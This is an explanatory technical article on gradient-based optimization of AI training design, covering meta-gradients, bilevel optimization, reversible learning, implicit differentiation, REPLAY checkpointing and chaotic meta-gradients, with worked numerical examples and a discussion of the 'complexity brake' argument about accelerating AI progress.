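# Gradient-Based Optimization of AI Design: Meta-Gradients, Differentiable Architecture Search and Learned Optimizers

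## The two loops of AI development and the case for differentiating both

Gradient-based optimization of AI design is a family of machine-learning methods that use calculus to choose the settings of a training run, such as how fast a model learns, which data it learns from, how its layers fit together, and even the rule that updates it. Developers already use calculus during training to adjust a neural network's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers it contains. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates whether a small increase would make the network's errors larger or smaller, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces them. But developers mostly choose the settings of the run by trial and error. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical practice as searching through a small set of standard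 options and keeping whichever produces the best model. Increasingly, an AI agent does this trial and error by editing the training code, as in the experiments in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026). The methods in this field replace some of the trial and error with derivatives.

### A model with one weight

A very small model can show both levels. Suppose a courier firm wants to predict a delivery's price from the parcel's weight, using the rule price = *w* × kilograms, where *w* is the model's only parameter. The model learns from two past deliveries: a 1 kg parcel that cost €2 and a 2 kg parcel that cost €5.

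Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model is. Here the loss is the sum of the squared errors, (*w* − 2)² + (2*w* − 5)². The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each weight. This model has only one weight, so its gradient has one entry, 10*w* − 24. Gradient descent repeatedly multiplies the gradient by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Starting from *w* = 0 with a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves to 1.2, then 1.8, then 2.1, halving its distance from the best value, 2.4, at each step.

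That is the inner loop, the ordinary training run in which the weights change step by step. The learning rate stays fixed throughout, so somebody had to choose it beforehand. A rate of 0.1 would have moved the weight to 2.4 in one step, while 0.25 would have moved it to 6 and then further from the target with each later step.

The outer loop is the process that changes how the inner loop is set up and evaluates the result. Any quantity fixed outside the inner loop, such as the learning rate, is a meta-parameter. Another is the strength *z* of a penalty, *z* × *w*², which the firm might add to the training loss to keep the model from following two possibly untypical deliveries too closely. With this penalty, the model becomes ridge regression, which is also the example used in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2018).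 Full training then gives *w* = 12/(5 + *z*).

To judge a value of *z*, the firm needs a delivery that the inner loop did not use, say a 3 kg parcel that cost €6. The squared error on this delivery is the validation loss. It is 1.44 with no penalty, zero with *z* = 1, and 2.25 with *z* = 3, where the penalty makes the weight too low. Someone working by trial and error would try all three and keep *z* = 1.

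We can instead use calculus to find how the validation loss changes with *z*. At *z* = 0, the validation loss rises by 7.2 per unit of *w*, and *w* falls by 0.48 per unit of *z*. By the chain rule, the validation loss changes by 7.2 × (−0.48) = −3.456 per unit of *z*. This is negative, so a stronger penalty would help. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 raises *z* to about 0.35 and cuts the validation loss from 1.44 to 0.54. The number −3.456 is a meta-gradient, the derivative of a trained model's performance with respect to a meta-parameter. Researchers also call it a hypergradient when, as here, the meta-parameter is a hyperparameter, one of the conventional numerical settings of a training run.

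### The general problem

Real systems have long lists of meta-parameters, so let *z* now stand for the whole list. Engstrom and colleagues write *A*(*z*) for the model that the training algorithm produces from those settings. If *V* is the validation loss, the task of the outer loop is:

minimize over *z* the value of *V*(*A*(*z*)).

When the inner loop finds the weights that minimize its own training loss *L*, this becomes a bilevel optimization problem, one minimization nested inside another:

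minimize over *z* the value of *V*(*ŵ*(*z*)), where *ŵ*(*z*) is the *w* that minimizes *L*(*w*, *z*).

Franceschi and colleagues showed that the same form covers meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks to get better at learning new ones. There *z* is whatever the tasks share, such as a common set of network layers. The goal of meta-learning is *z* itself rather than the models trained on individual tasks, whereas someone tuning a penalty wants the final model and has no further use for *z*.

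The two levels need separate data. If the courier firm judged *z* by the two deliveries it trained on, it would always choose no penalty, because a penalty can only worsen the fit to them. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this as the reason for holding data back, and adds that the outer loop can overfit the validation data too if it reuses the same data repeatedly.

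A second complication is that training a neural network almost never reaches an exact minimum. Developers stop after some number of steps, *T*. Franceschi and colleagues therefore replace the exact inner solution with the weights after *T* steps. They prove that, under some continuity conditions, the solutions of this approximate problem approach those of the exact one as *T* grows. The proof requires the inner problem to have a single minimizer. The courier model meets this requirement, but neural networks in general do not, and training may reach a minimizer with a worse validation loss than another that fits the training data equally well.

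Approximating the inner problem with a finite training run lets the outer loop tune the training process itself. In the exact problem, the minimum is at 2.4 whatever the learning rate, so the derivative with respect to the learning rate is zero. After three steps of training, however, the weight is at 2.1 with one learning rate and at a different value with another, so the outer loop can use the derivative to adjust the learning rate.

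### What a gradient costs

The case for using derivatives in the outer loop rests on how much computation they take. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov et al., 2026) describes the classical view of optimization, which treats the function to be minimized as a black box. In the most restricted version, a method can submit a point and receive only the function's value there. It then has to estimate derivatives by finite differences, evaluating the function once at the current point and once more after changing each input in turn while holding the others fixed. This takes *d* + 1 evaluations for *d* inputs and gives only approximate derivatives. In the courier example, changing *z* from 0 to 0.1 gives an estimate of −3.19, while the true derivative is −3.456.

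Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks, uses the internal steps of the program that computes the loss. These steps are a long sequence of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, each with a known derivative. The computer first runs the program forwards and stores the intermediate results. It then goes through the operations in reverse, starting with how strongly the loss depends on the last intermediate result, using that to find the dependence on the results that fed into it, and continuing back to the inputs. This is efficient because a billion weights may all affect the loss through the same late operation, and the backward pass computes that operation's influence once for all of them.

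Each operation adds only a limited amount of backward work, so computing the whole gradient takes a fixed multiple of the computation for one evaluation, however many inputs there are. This is the Baur–Strassen theorem, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls "one of the pillars of modern machine learning". *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the multiple at typically two to three and always below six, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says it is often four to five.

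A cautious estimate is that backpropagation takes about as much computation as five evaluations of the function. For a function with 10 inputs, finite differences need 11 evaluations, so the saving hardly matters. For a function with one billion inputs, finite differences need 1,000,000,001 evaluations, while backpropagation still takes the equivalent of about five. If one evaluation takes a second, finite differences take nearly 32 years to compute a gradient and backpropagation takes about five seconds, and training needs a new gradient at every step.

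In the outer loop, a single evaluation is an entire training run, so finite differences on a thousand meta-parameters would take 1,001 training runs for one outer step. But a training run is a computer program made of differentiable operations, so the theorem applies to it too, and the exact meta-gradient should take about as much computation as a handful of runs. Franceschi and colleagues report that random search had handled a few dozen hyperparameters and model-based search a few hundred, whereas gradient methods could tune about as many hyperparameters as a model has weights. Choosing training data calls for that sort of scale. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a pool of *n* candidate examples contains 2ⁿ possible training sets, far too many to cover with a grid of standard options.

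The theorem bounds the number of operations but not the memory needed to store the intermediate results for the backward pass. Stored naively, the intermediate results from training even a toy image classifier would fill terabytes, according to Engstrom and colleagues, and much of the work on computing meta-gradients has gone into avoiding that. The bound also covers computing the gradient at only one point. It doesn't establish how many outer steps a search will need, or whether the gradient is a useful guide to what happens a step away.

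### Which decisions have a derivative

A gradient exists only where a small change is possible, and design decisions differ in how far they allow one.

Some design choices are already continuous, such as the learning rate, the strength of a penalty, and the momentum coefficient, which sets how much of one update carries over into the next. A learning rate can change from 0.05 to 0.051, for example. Researchers can apply the chain rule to these choices without reformulating them first.

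Others are choices from a list, which researchers can make continuous through relaxation. Suppose a designer must choose between layer types P and Q. There is no layer type between them, but the network can contain both and pass on a mixture of their outputs, *a* × P + (1 − *a*) × Q, with *a* between 0 and 1. The validation loss then has a derivative with respect to *a*. When the search ends, the designer keeps the layer with the larger share and deletes the other, hoping that the remaining layer will work alone. Researchers can also relax the yes-or-no choice of whether to include a document in the training data, by giving the document a continuous weight in the training loss. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) computes the derivative of a target loss with respect to such weights.

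Other decisions are open-ended, with no list of options to mix. Before anyone had thought of the attention layer, on which today's language models depend, no mixture could have included it, so there was no *a* to adjust. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Classical and gradient-based methods search a fixed, structured space defined in advance. Agents that write code can in principle go outside that space, but they would add little to the older tools if they only tuned numerical settings.

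The line is blurry because a large enough continuous space can contain designs that nobody has written down. In the formulation of Franceschi and colleagues, the inner loop's update rule can be a neural network whose weights are among the meta-parameters. Gradient descent on those weights could find a rule that nobody proposed, though a person still has to decide that the rule should be a network and what information it should receive.

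### The complexity brake and the reply to it

How much of AI design gradients can optimize matters to an older argument about whether AI progress can accelerate. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the forecast that ever-smarter machines would soon surpass all human abilities. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because the software would require a scientifically deep understanding of cognition. They also argued that understanding of natural systems tends to get harder to extend as it deepens, since each level requires more specialized knowledge and more elaborate theories. They called this the complexity brake. Their main example was the brain. In a passage that Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes at length, they contrast a computer's billions of identical transistors with neural circuits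 that evolution has shaped individually. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a step-by-step reconstruction of the argument by the research group AI Impacts, shows that the brake also applies to attempts to build intelligence without copying the brain. AI Impacts objects that the essay offers no measure of the rate of progress in either field, so readers cannot tell whether slow progress would still be enough to reach the goal by a given date.

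*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011), published that same October, disputes the premise that building requires understanding. It argues that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand. This objection is weak because Allen and Greaves had already argued that a scan is of little use without knowledge of how the scanned parts behave.

Deep learning has since given the reply much stronger support, because it copies nothing. Gradient descent improves systems that nobody understands. The backward pass needs the derivative of each elementary operation but no theory of what the operations accomplish together, and the compute it takes depends on the number of operations, however complicated the resulting system is. Sutton (2019) generalized this point in *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably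 complex" and that researchers should therefore build in only the methods that can find and capture such complexity. Practice supports this view. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, concedes that developers do not understand how their own models work, and repeats a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

This refutes the claim that software cannot advance without a deep theory of cognition, but it doesn't address the broader worry about diminishing returns. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) treats the complexity brake as an example of that worry. If each generation of a system improves by half as much as the one before, its intelligence never exceeds double the starting level. This limit applies whether or not anyone understands the improvements.

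The reply also draws all its evidence from the inner loop. According to Amodei, developers do set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm. These are outer-loop decisions, and an AI would have to make them to improve AI. If making them well depends on understanding why training works, the brake may still apply to the design, even if it no longer applies to the weights. If gradients can be used to find good choices without anyone knowing why they are good, the reply to Allen and Greaves is much stronger. Does the efficiency of gradient descent in setting a model's weights extend to decisions about how to train it?

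## How to compute a gradient through a training run

Developers can use gradients to guide design decisions only if they have enough compute and memory to calculate them. Memory is the main obstacle, because the backward pass needs intermediate results from the whole training run. Methods for computing meta-gradients differ mainly in how they avoid storing these results.

### The chain rule over training steps

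Let *s*(*t*) be the state of a training run after *t* steps. The state contains the weights and anything else the optimizer carries from one step to the next. Adam, a standard optimizer for large networks, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, so its state holds three numbers per weight. If *z* is the list of meta-parameters, each step has the form

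*s*(*t* + 1) = *h*(*s*(*t*), *z*),

where *h* is the update rule. Engstrom and colleagues point out that most large-scale training algorithms fit this form. After *T* steps, the outer loop measures the validation loss *V* of the final state.

A small change in *z* alters every step. Its effect on one step then passes through all the later steps, which may enlarge or shrink it. The chain rule adds up these contributions:

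d*V*/d*z* = sum over *t* from 0 to *T* − 1 of [d*V*/d*s*(*t* + 1)] × [∂*h*(*s*(*t*), *z*)/∂*z*].

The second factor is the direct effect of *z* on a single step. The first is the sensitivity of the final loss to the state after that step. The sensitivities follow from one another, starting with the last, which is just the gradient of the validation loss at the end of training:

d*V*/d*s*(*t*) = [d*V*/d*s*(*t* + 1)] × [∂*h*(*s*(*t*), *z*)/∂*s*(*t*)].

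Treating the training steps as one long computation and differentiating through it in this way is called unrolling.

To illustrate the sum, suppose a model has one weight, *θ*, and its loss is ½*aθ*², a bowl whose steepness depends on *a* and whose lowest point is at zero. The outer loop chooses the learning rate, *η*, and evaluates it with the same loss. This is acceptable because optimizer settings can be tuned on the training data, whereas penalties usually need separate validation data, as *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) explains.

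The gradient is *aθ*, so each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight by 1 − *ηa*. After *T* steps from a starting weight *θ*₀, the loss is ½*a*(1 − *ηa*)²ᵀ*θ*₀². Its derivative with respect to the learning rate is

d*L*/d*η* = −*a*²*T*(1 − *ηa*)²ᵀ⁻¹*θ*₀².

With *a* = 1, *θ*₀ = 1, *η* = 0.1 and *T* = 10, the derivative is −10 × 0.9¹⁹, or about −1.35. It is negative, so a slightly larger learning rate would lower the final loss. Raising *η* to 0.11 reduces the loss from 0.061 to 0.049.

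Each of the ten steps contributes −0.135 to the total. Changing the learning rate has the largest direct effect on the first step, when the weight is still far from zero, but the nine later steps shrink that effect to 39% of its original size. The direct effect on the last step is only 39% as large as on the first, but no later step shrinks it. With a learning rate above 2, each step would enlarge the effects of earlier ones, which is how meta-gradients can explode.

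In a network with many weights, the factor 1 − *ηa* becomes the matrix *I* − *ηH*. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss for every pair of weights. Second derivatives appear because each training step already uses a gradient, and the outer loop differentiates that gradient again. With a billion weights, *H* would have a billion billion entries. But the calculation only needs the product of *H* and a vector, which standard software can compute without building the matrix, using a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient.

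### Accumulating forward or in reverse

Franceschi and colleagues derive two ways of computing the sum. The forward method keeps track of *Z*(*t*), the derivative of the current state with respect to the meta-parameters, and updates it alongside training:

*Z*(*t* + 1) = [∂*h*/∂*s*(*t*)] × *Z*(*t*) + ∂*h*/∂*z*.

In the example, *Z* starts at 0, moves to −1, −1.8 and −2.43, and reaches −3.87 after ten steps. Multiplying this by the gradient of the final loss, 0.349, gives −1.35 again. The computer can overwrite old states, so memory doesn't grow with the length of training. It can also compute a meta-gradient and adjust the meta-parameters while training continues.

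*Z* needs a separate column for each meta-parameter, and each column is as large as the state, so a thousand meta-parameters need either a thousand times the memory or a thousand separate passes. If every training step has its own learning rate, *Z* has as many columns as there are steps. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* (2020) keeps forward accumulation practical by making many steps share a hyperparameter.

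Reverse accumulation carries the sensitivities backwards instead. It needs only one vector the size of the state, however many meta-parameters there are, which makes the Baur–Strassen saving possible. But it uses the states in the reverse of the order training produces them. In the example, it starts with the final sensitivity, 0.349, and needs the weight after nine steps, then the weight after eight, and so on.

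The computer can save only the state after each step, rather than every operation, and recompute the operations inside one step at a time. Even this takes too much memory for a large model. With four bytes per number, the Adam state of a model with one billion weights takes 12 GB, and saving it at each of 10,000 steps takes 120 TB.

### Running training backwards

*Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) avoids storing the states by reconstructing them in reverse from the final one. Plain gradient descent doesn't allow this, because undoing a step requires the gradient at the previous weights, which are not yet known.

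Momentum provides the information needed to reverse a training step. An optimizer with momentum keeps a velocity for each weight, which is a running average of past gradients with the sign reversed, and moves the weight by the learning rate times the velocity. Subtracting that movement from the final weights gives the previous weights. The computer can then calculate the gradient at those weights, remove its contribution from the velocity, and divide by the momentum coefficient to get the previous velocity. It can repeat this process back to the start of training.

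If arithmetic were exact, the computer would need to keep only the final state, but rounding errors make the method fail. If the momentum coefficient is 0.9, every forward step multiplies the velocity by 0.9 and rounding discards its last digits. Every backward step divides by 0.9, which enlarges the existing errors by 11%. After 100 backward steps, an early error is about 38,000 times as large. Maclaurin and colleagues explain that optimization inherently loses some information. Ideally, training would reach the same best solution from every starting point, so the starting point could not be recovered from that solution.

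They save the discarded digits by storing weights and velocities as integers and keeping the remainder of each division. Halving 7, for example, gives 3 with a remainder of 1, and together these are enough to recover the 7. Multiplying by 0.9 discards only about 0.15 bits per number on average, and a coding scheme stores the remainders in little more space than that. For a billion weights and 10,000 steps, the remainders take about 190 GB, while saving a new 32-bit number for each weight at every step would take 40 TB, about 200 times as much.

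The method requires each optimizer step to be reversible, which excludes plain gradient descent. According to Engstrom and colleagues, it also needs a fixed-precision number format that current large-scale training doesn't support, and this has kept it from becoming a general solution.

### Using only the end of training

Implicit differentiation needs no record of the path that training took. It assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient of the training loss is zero. If *z* changes slightly, the minimum moves, and the gradient has to be zero at the new minimum too. This condition determines how the trained weights *ŵ* respond:

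d*ŵ*/d*z* = −*H*⁻¹*M*,

where *H*⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian and *M* is the derivative of the training gradient with respect to *z*. For the courier firm's price model without a penalty, *H* is 10 and *M* is twice the weight, or 4.8. The formula gives −0.48, which matches the direct calculation.

Inverting *H* exactly for a large network is impossible in practice, because the work grows with the cube of the number of weights. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, approximate the inverse with the first few terms of a Neumann series:

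*H*⁻¹ ≈ *α*[*I* + (*I* − *αH*) + (*I* − *αH*)² + …],

where *α* is a small step size. Each extra term takes one more multiplication by *H*. In the courier model with *α* = 0.05, the first three terms are 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125. They add up to 0.0875, and the full series reaches the correct value, 0.1.

Lorraine and colleagues prove that using a given number of terms of this series is the same as unrolling that number of training steps from the minimum. Since the weights don't move there, every term can use the same copy of them, whereas ordinary unrolling has to keep a different copy for each step. Memory use therefore stays constant as the number of terms grows.

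To see how much accuracy this loses, they trained an image classifier together with a second network that altered its training images. The second network's 6,659 weights were the meta-parameters. Test accuracy was 94.6% with three Neumann terms, almost the same as the 94.7% with three unrolled steps. It was 92.6% when the second network was left untuned. This comparison did not include a derivative through the whole run.

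*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes two errors that remain in practice: training stops short of the minimum, and the computer only approximates the effect of the inverse Hessian. Adding terms to the series reduces the second error but not the first, which can be large. Suppose the courier firm stops training after three steps, when the weight is 2.1. The true derivative of the validation loss with respect to the penalty is then −0.43, but the implicit formula gives −0.76. The values differ because the formula calculates how far the minimum would move, and the weight can't move that far in three steps.

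Large networks can also violate the assumption that the Hessian has an inverse. A network with more weights than it needs can fit the training data in many ways. If its weights can move between these solutions without changing the loss, the Hessian is zero in those directions and has no inverse. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) shows that a shortened Neumann series still gives an answer, because it approximates the inverse of a slightly modified Hessian. The answer depends partly on the number of terms. Conjugate gradient, an older method for solving the same equations, works poorly when the loss is much steeper in some directions than others, according to *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023).

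Implicit differentiation is also unsuitable for tuning optimizer settings such as the learning rate, because they don't move the minimum. In the earlier example with ten training steps, it gives a derivative of zero instead of −1.35.

### Saving a few states and replaying the rest

REPLAY, Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, works only if the computer can repeat a training run exactly, but the run need not be finished or reversible. If all the random choices are fixed, including the order of the data, the computer can delete a state and later recover it by retraining from an earlier one. For instance, saving every second state halves the memory but requires repeating half of the steps.

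Maclaurin and colleagues had considered this approach, called checkpointing, and concluded that it would still take too much memory for large networks trained over thousands of steps. REPLAY uses much less memory by nesting checkpoints in a tree. Each branch splits into *k* smaller ones, and the user chooses *k*.

Take a run of 10,000 steps with *k* = 10. An ordinary training run first produces the final model. REPLAY then works backwards as follows:

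1. It retrains from the start, saving the state at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 9,000.
2. It retrains from step 9,000, saving every hundredth state up to 9,900.
3. It retrains from step 9,900, saving every tenth state up to 9,990.
4. It retrains from step 9,990, saving every state, and carries the sensitivities backwards through this short stretch.
5. It deletes those states, retrains from step 9,980 to recover the ten before them, and continues towards the start. Whenever it finishes a larger branch, it deletes that branch's checkpoints and opens the one before it.

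The tree has log_*k*(*T*) levels, in this case four, because 10⁴ = 10,000. Memory holds at most *k* states per level, so it grows as O(*k* log_*k*(*T*)). Here that is 40 states instead of 10,000. Retraining covers the whole run about once per level, so the total computation is about 1 + log_*k*(*T*) training runs, here five, plus the backward passes through the individual steps.

A larger *k* uses more memory but repeats less training. These are the approximate requirements for the billion-weight model, with 12 GB per state:

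| *k* | Saved states | Memory | Training runs, excluding backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 320 GB | 14 |
| 10 | 40 | 480 GB | 5 |
| 100 | 200 | 2.4 TB | 3 |

If the computer doesn't repeat a run exactly, the recovered states differ from the originals and the derivative is no longer exact. Even a perfect replay gives the derivative for only one set of starting weights and one order of the data, so a learning rate tuned that way might overfit to that run. Maclaurin and colleagues guarded against this by choosing new random starting weights and data batches for each outer step.

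In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) checked REPLAY's derivatives against actual retraining. They calculated how changing the weight given to each training example would affect a model's loss on a test example, and used this to predict the loss after removing a random 1% of the training data. They then retrained without that data. For a small image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods, which approximate the derivative. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

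This is strong evidence that exact derivatives can be worth computing, but it comes from training setups in which small changes to the data have steady effects. In many standard setups they don't, and an exact derivative may then poorly predict the effect of any real change. REPLAY has nevertheless been applied to other kinds of model. *GUILD* (2026) uses it to trace how each recorded demonstration affects the performance of a robot trained to imitate them.

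### Making each step cheaper to differentiate

REPLAY reduces the number of states in memory, but differentiating through even one training step can fill a computer's fast memory. Each step contains a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient. Standard software differentiates the step by running backwards through both passes, so it has to store the intermediate results of both.

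*Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) shows how to avoid much of this storage by using the symmetry of the Hessian. The second derivative for weights *i* and *j* is the same in either order, so multiplying the Hessian by a vector on the left gives the same numbers as multiplying it by that vector on the right. The product with the vector on the right is the rate at which the training gradient changes as the weights move in the direction of the vector. Forward differentiation can compute this rate alongside the gradient and discard intermediate results as it goes. The outer calculation still runs backwards through the training steps, which is why the method is called mixed-mode.

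Developers need to change only a few lines of code to use the new method. Kemaev and colleagues found that all the public meta-gradient software they checked used the more wasteful approach, and that in their tests compilers, the programs that translate code for the hardware, didn't make the saving automatically. They tested the method on three outer-loop tasks, using language models with 57 million to 306 million weights. It cut the memory for intermediate results by about 75% or more in 80% of the configurations, and by over 90% in the best cases. Computing time fell by a median of 12% and at most 25%.

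These runs had only two, four or eight inner steps. That is enough to test how much memory the method saves within each step, but the method still has to store states between steps, and the memory for those states grows with the length of training. In principle, a developer could use REPLAY for the stored states and mixed-mode differentiation inside each step.

The symmetry depends on the training loss having continuous second derivatives. This condition fails at the corners of functions such as ReLU, which is common in neural networks and replaces negative numbers with zero. The problem is usually minor because a calculation rarely lands exactly on a corner.

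### What one meta-gradient costs

In practice, an exact meta-gradient takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model, according to Ilyas and Engstrom. This is close to the computation of a few training runs, which follows from the Baur–Strassen theorem, and the amount hardly depends on the number of meta-parameters.

The validation measure can also be elaborate, because the computer has to calculate its gradient only once, at the final weights, to start the backward pass. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* points out that a measure taking several minutes to evaluate, far too slow for ordinary training, would barely lengthen the computation of a meta-gradient.

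REPLAY needs a separate backward pass through training for each result, so finding how the training data affects a thousand predictions takes a thousand passes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of backward passes by differentiating weighted combinations of predictions. It adds a forward pass to each replay and uses the results to estimate the effects on individual predictions. The outer loop usually needs the gradient of only one overall loss, so it doesn't need a separate pass for each prediction.

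Its larger problem is that each meta-gradient is used for only one outer step. Maclaurin and colleagues typically took 50 outer steps. With REPLAY, 50 steps would take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs. That may be reasonable for a small model, but a developer with only enough compute to train its largest model once couldn't compute even one exact meta-gradient for it. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* calls solving the full-run problem outright "computationally infeasible" and instead differentiates through segments of training, often using a smaller model.

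Implicit differentiation takes much less computation because it doesn't require a new training run for each outer step. Lorraine and colleagues alternate between updating the weights and updating the hyperparameters, so the search takes only a few times as much computation as ordinary training. But the weights are still changing during the search, so the formula's central assumption holds only approximately.

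## Why correct meta-gradients can be useless: chaos, truncation and short horizons

A developer with enough compute to calculate an exact meta-gradient may still be unable to use it. A derivative gives the effect of an infinitely small change, but the outer loop has to make finite changes. If the validation loss jumps up and down as a meta-parameter changes, the slope at one value is a poor guide to the loss at nearby values.

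### How small changes grow during training

The one-weight model from the previous section shows how a meta-gradient can become enormous. With *a* = 1, each training step multiplies the weight by 1 − *η*, where *η* is the learning rate. At *η* = 2.5 the factor is −1.5, so the weight changes sign and moves further from zero at each step. After ten steps the loss has risen from 0.5 to about 1,660, and its derivative with respect to the learning rate is about 22,000.

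The derivative has the right sign, since a lower learning rate would help, but its size makes it hard to use. An outer step size of 0.1 would change the learning rate from 2.5 to about −2,200. A step size of 0.00005 would lower it to a workable 1.4, but at a learning rate of 0.1, where the derivative is only −1.35, the same step size would change the learning rate by less than 0.0001. At a learning rate of 2.5, the derivative also grows with the length of the run, and after 105 steps it exceeds 3.4 × 10³⁸, the largest value a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold, so the computer records infinity.

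The same thing can happen in a model of any size. Let *J*(*t*) be the Jacobian of training step *t*, the table of derivatives of every number in the new state with respect to every number in the old one. The sensitivity of the final loss to an earlier state is then a long product:

d*V*/d*s*(*t*) = [d*V*/d*s*(*T*)] × *J*(*T* − 1) × *J*(*T* − 2) × … × *J*(*t*).

An eigenvalue of a Jacobian is the factor by which the Jacobian scales a change in a particular direction. If the eigenvalues are typically below one in magnitude, early changes fade, but if some are typically above one, the product of the Jacobians can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

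For plain gradient descent, a direction where the loss has curvature *λ* has the eigenvalue 1 − *ηλ*. Its magnitude exceeds 1 when *ηλ* is above 2, as in the example. It also exceeds 1 at any learning rate when the loss curves downwards, as at the top of a ridge between two valleys. Two runs that pass close together near a ridge can end up in different valleys.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, give an example with one weight and the loss *w*²(*w* − 3)(*w* − 4). This loss has a valley at zero and a deeper one at about 3.5. Starting from −1.2, an optimizer with low momentum stops in the first valley, and one with slightly more momentum reaches the second. With still more momentum, the weight swings between the two valleys before settling in one. The loss after a few training steps changes smoothly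 with the momentum coefficient, but after many steps it has near-vertical cliffs at the coefficients where the weight switches from ending in one valley to ending in the other.

A small neural network behaved similarly. It was trained for 40 steps at each of 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of about 1%, with the same random choices in every run. The runs stayed close together at first, then separated and produced very different models.

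This sensitivity is called chaos. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences grow until they determine the outcome. In a chaotic run, the derivative can explode while the loss stays in its usual range, whereas in the one-weight example both explode. A correct derivative is then useless, because the slope it gives can hold only over a tiny change in the meta-parameter. If the loss always lies between 0 and 10, for example, a slope of 22,000 must level off or reverse before the meta-parameter has changed by 0.0005.

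In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in several kinds of system. In one experiment, a learned optimizer, a small neural network that computes weight updates, trained an image classifier on a single fixed batch of data. Although nothing in the run was random, the loss became a jagged function of the optimizer's weights as the number of steps increased. Many directions of change in those weights still gave smooth losses, and the researchers chose the one they plotted from ten candidates because it showed the problem clearly. The variance of the meta-gradient grew modestly at some settings and exponentially at others.

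They tested the explanation on a simulated four-legged robot, where each step of the physics simulation replaces a training step. When the network controlling the robot started with ordinary weights, many eigenvalues of the Jacobian exceeded one and the gradient exploded. When they multiplied those starting weights by 0.01, the eigenvalues stayed close to one and the gradient did not explode.

Clipping limits the size of a gradient before it is used, but no combination of learning rate and clipping strength produced a useful controller for the robot. Averaging over many noisy runs works in principle, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. If the error in each run grows a hundredfold, keeping the same accuracy takes 10,000 times as many runs.

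### Redesigning training so that its gradients are useful

A robot designer can't remove chaos from physics, but a model developer can switch to a less chaotic training procedure, as long as it still produces a good model. Engstrom and colleagues did this after finding that the exact meta-gradients of standard training were often infinite and generally unhelpful.

They started from smoothness, which in optimization theory limits how quickly a gradient can change. If *F*(*z*) is the validation loss after training with meta-parameters *z*, then *F* is *β*-smooth when moving a distance *r* changes its gradient by at most *β* × *r*. A gradient step of size 1/*β* then lowers the loss by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2*β*. A jagged loss has a very large *β*, so only tiny steps are guaranteed to lower it.

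Nobody can check every possible change to a training run, so Engstrom and colleagues measure smoothness in one direction, *v*. They train three models, at *z*, *z* + *hv* and *z* + 2*hv*, where *h* is a small fixed number. Metasmoothness is the difference between the two slopes, divided by *h*:

*S* = |[*F*(*z* + 2*hv*) − *F*(*z* + *hv*)]/*h* − [*F*(*z* + *hv*) − *F*(*z*)]/*h*| / *h*.

Suppose *h* is 0.1. If the three losses are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46, both slopes are −0.2 and *S* is zero, which means perfectly smooth. If the third loss is 0.55 instead, the second slope is 0.7 and *S* is 9.

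A value such as 9 is hard to interpret, and it depends on the choice of validation loss. The practical version of the measure therefore compares the trained weights themselves, checking whether each weight moves in the same direction from the second model to the third as from the first to the second. Agreement counts as +1 and disagreement as −1, and weights that change more between the first model and the third count for more. A higher score is better in this version, and the maximum is 1. Suppose a model has two weights. One goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.5, and the other from 1.0 to 1.3 to 1.2. The first agrees and has a net change of 0.5, while the second disagrees and has a net change of 0.2, so the score is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 0.43.

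They applied this test to a small image classifier, using changes to the pixels of 1,000 training images as the meta-parameters. Standard training scored poorly. The two crucial changes were scaling down the network's final outputs and placing batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, before each nonlinear function instead of after it. Widening the network also helped. All the setups they compared reached roughly 90% to 92% accuracy, and the smoothest were close to the best, although the most accurate were not always smooth.

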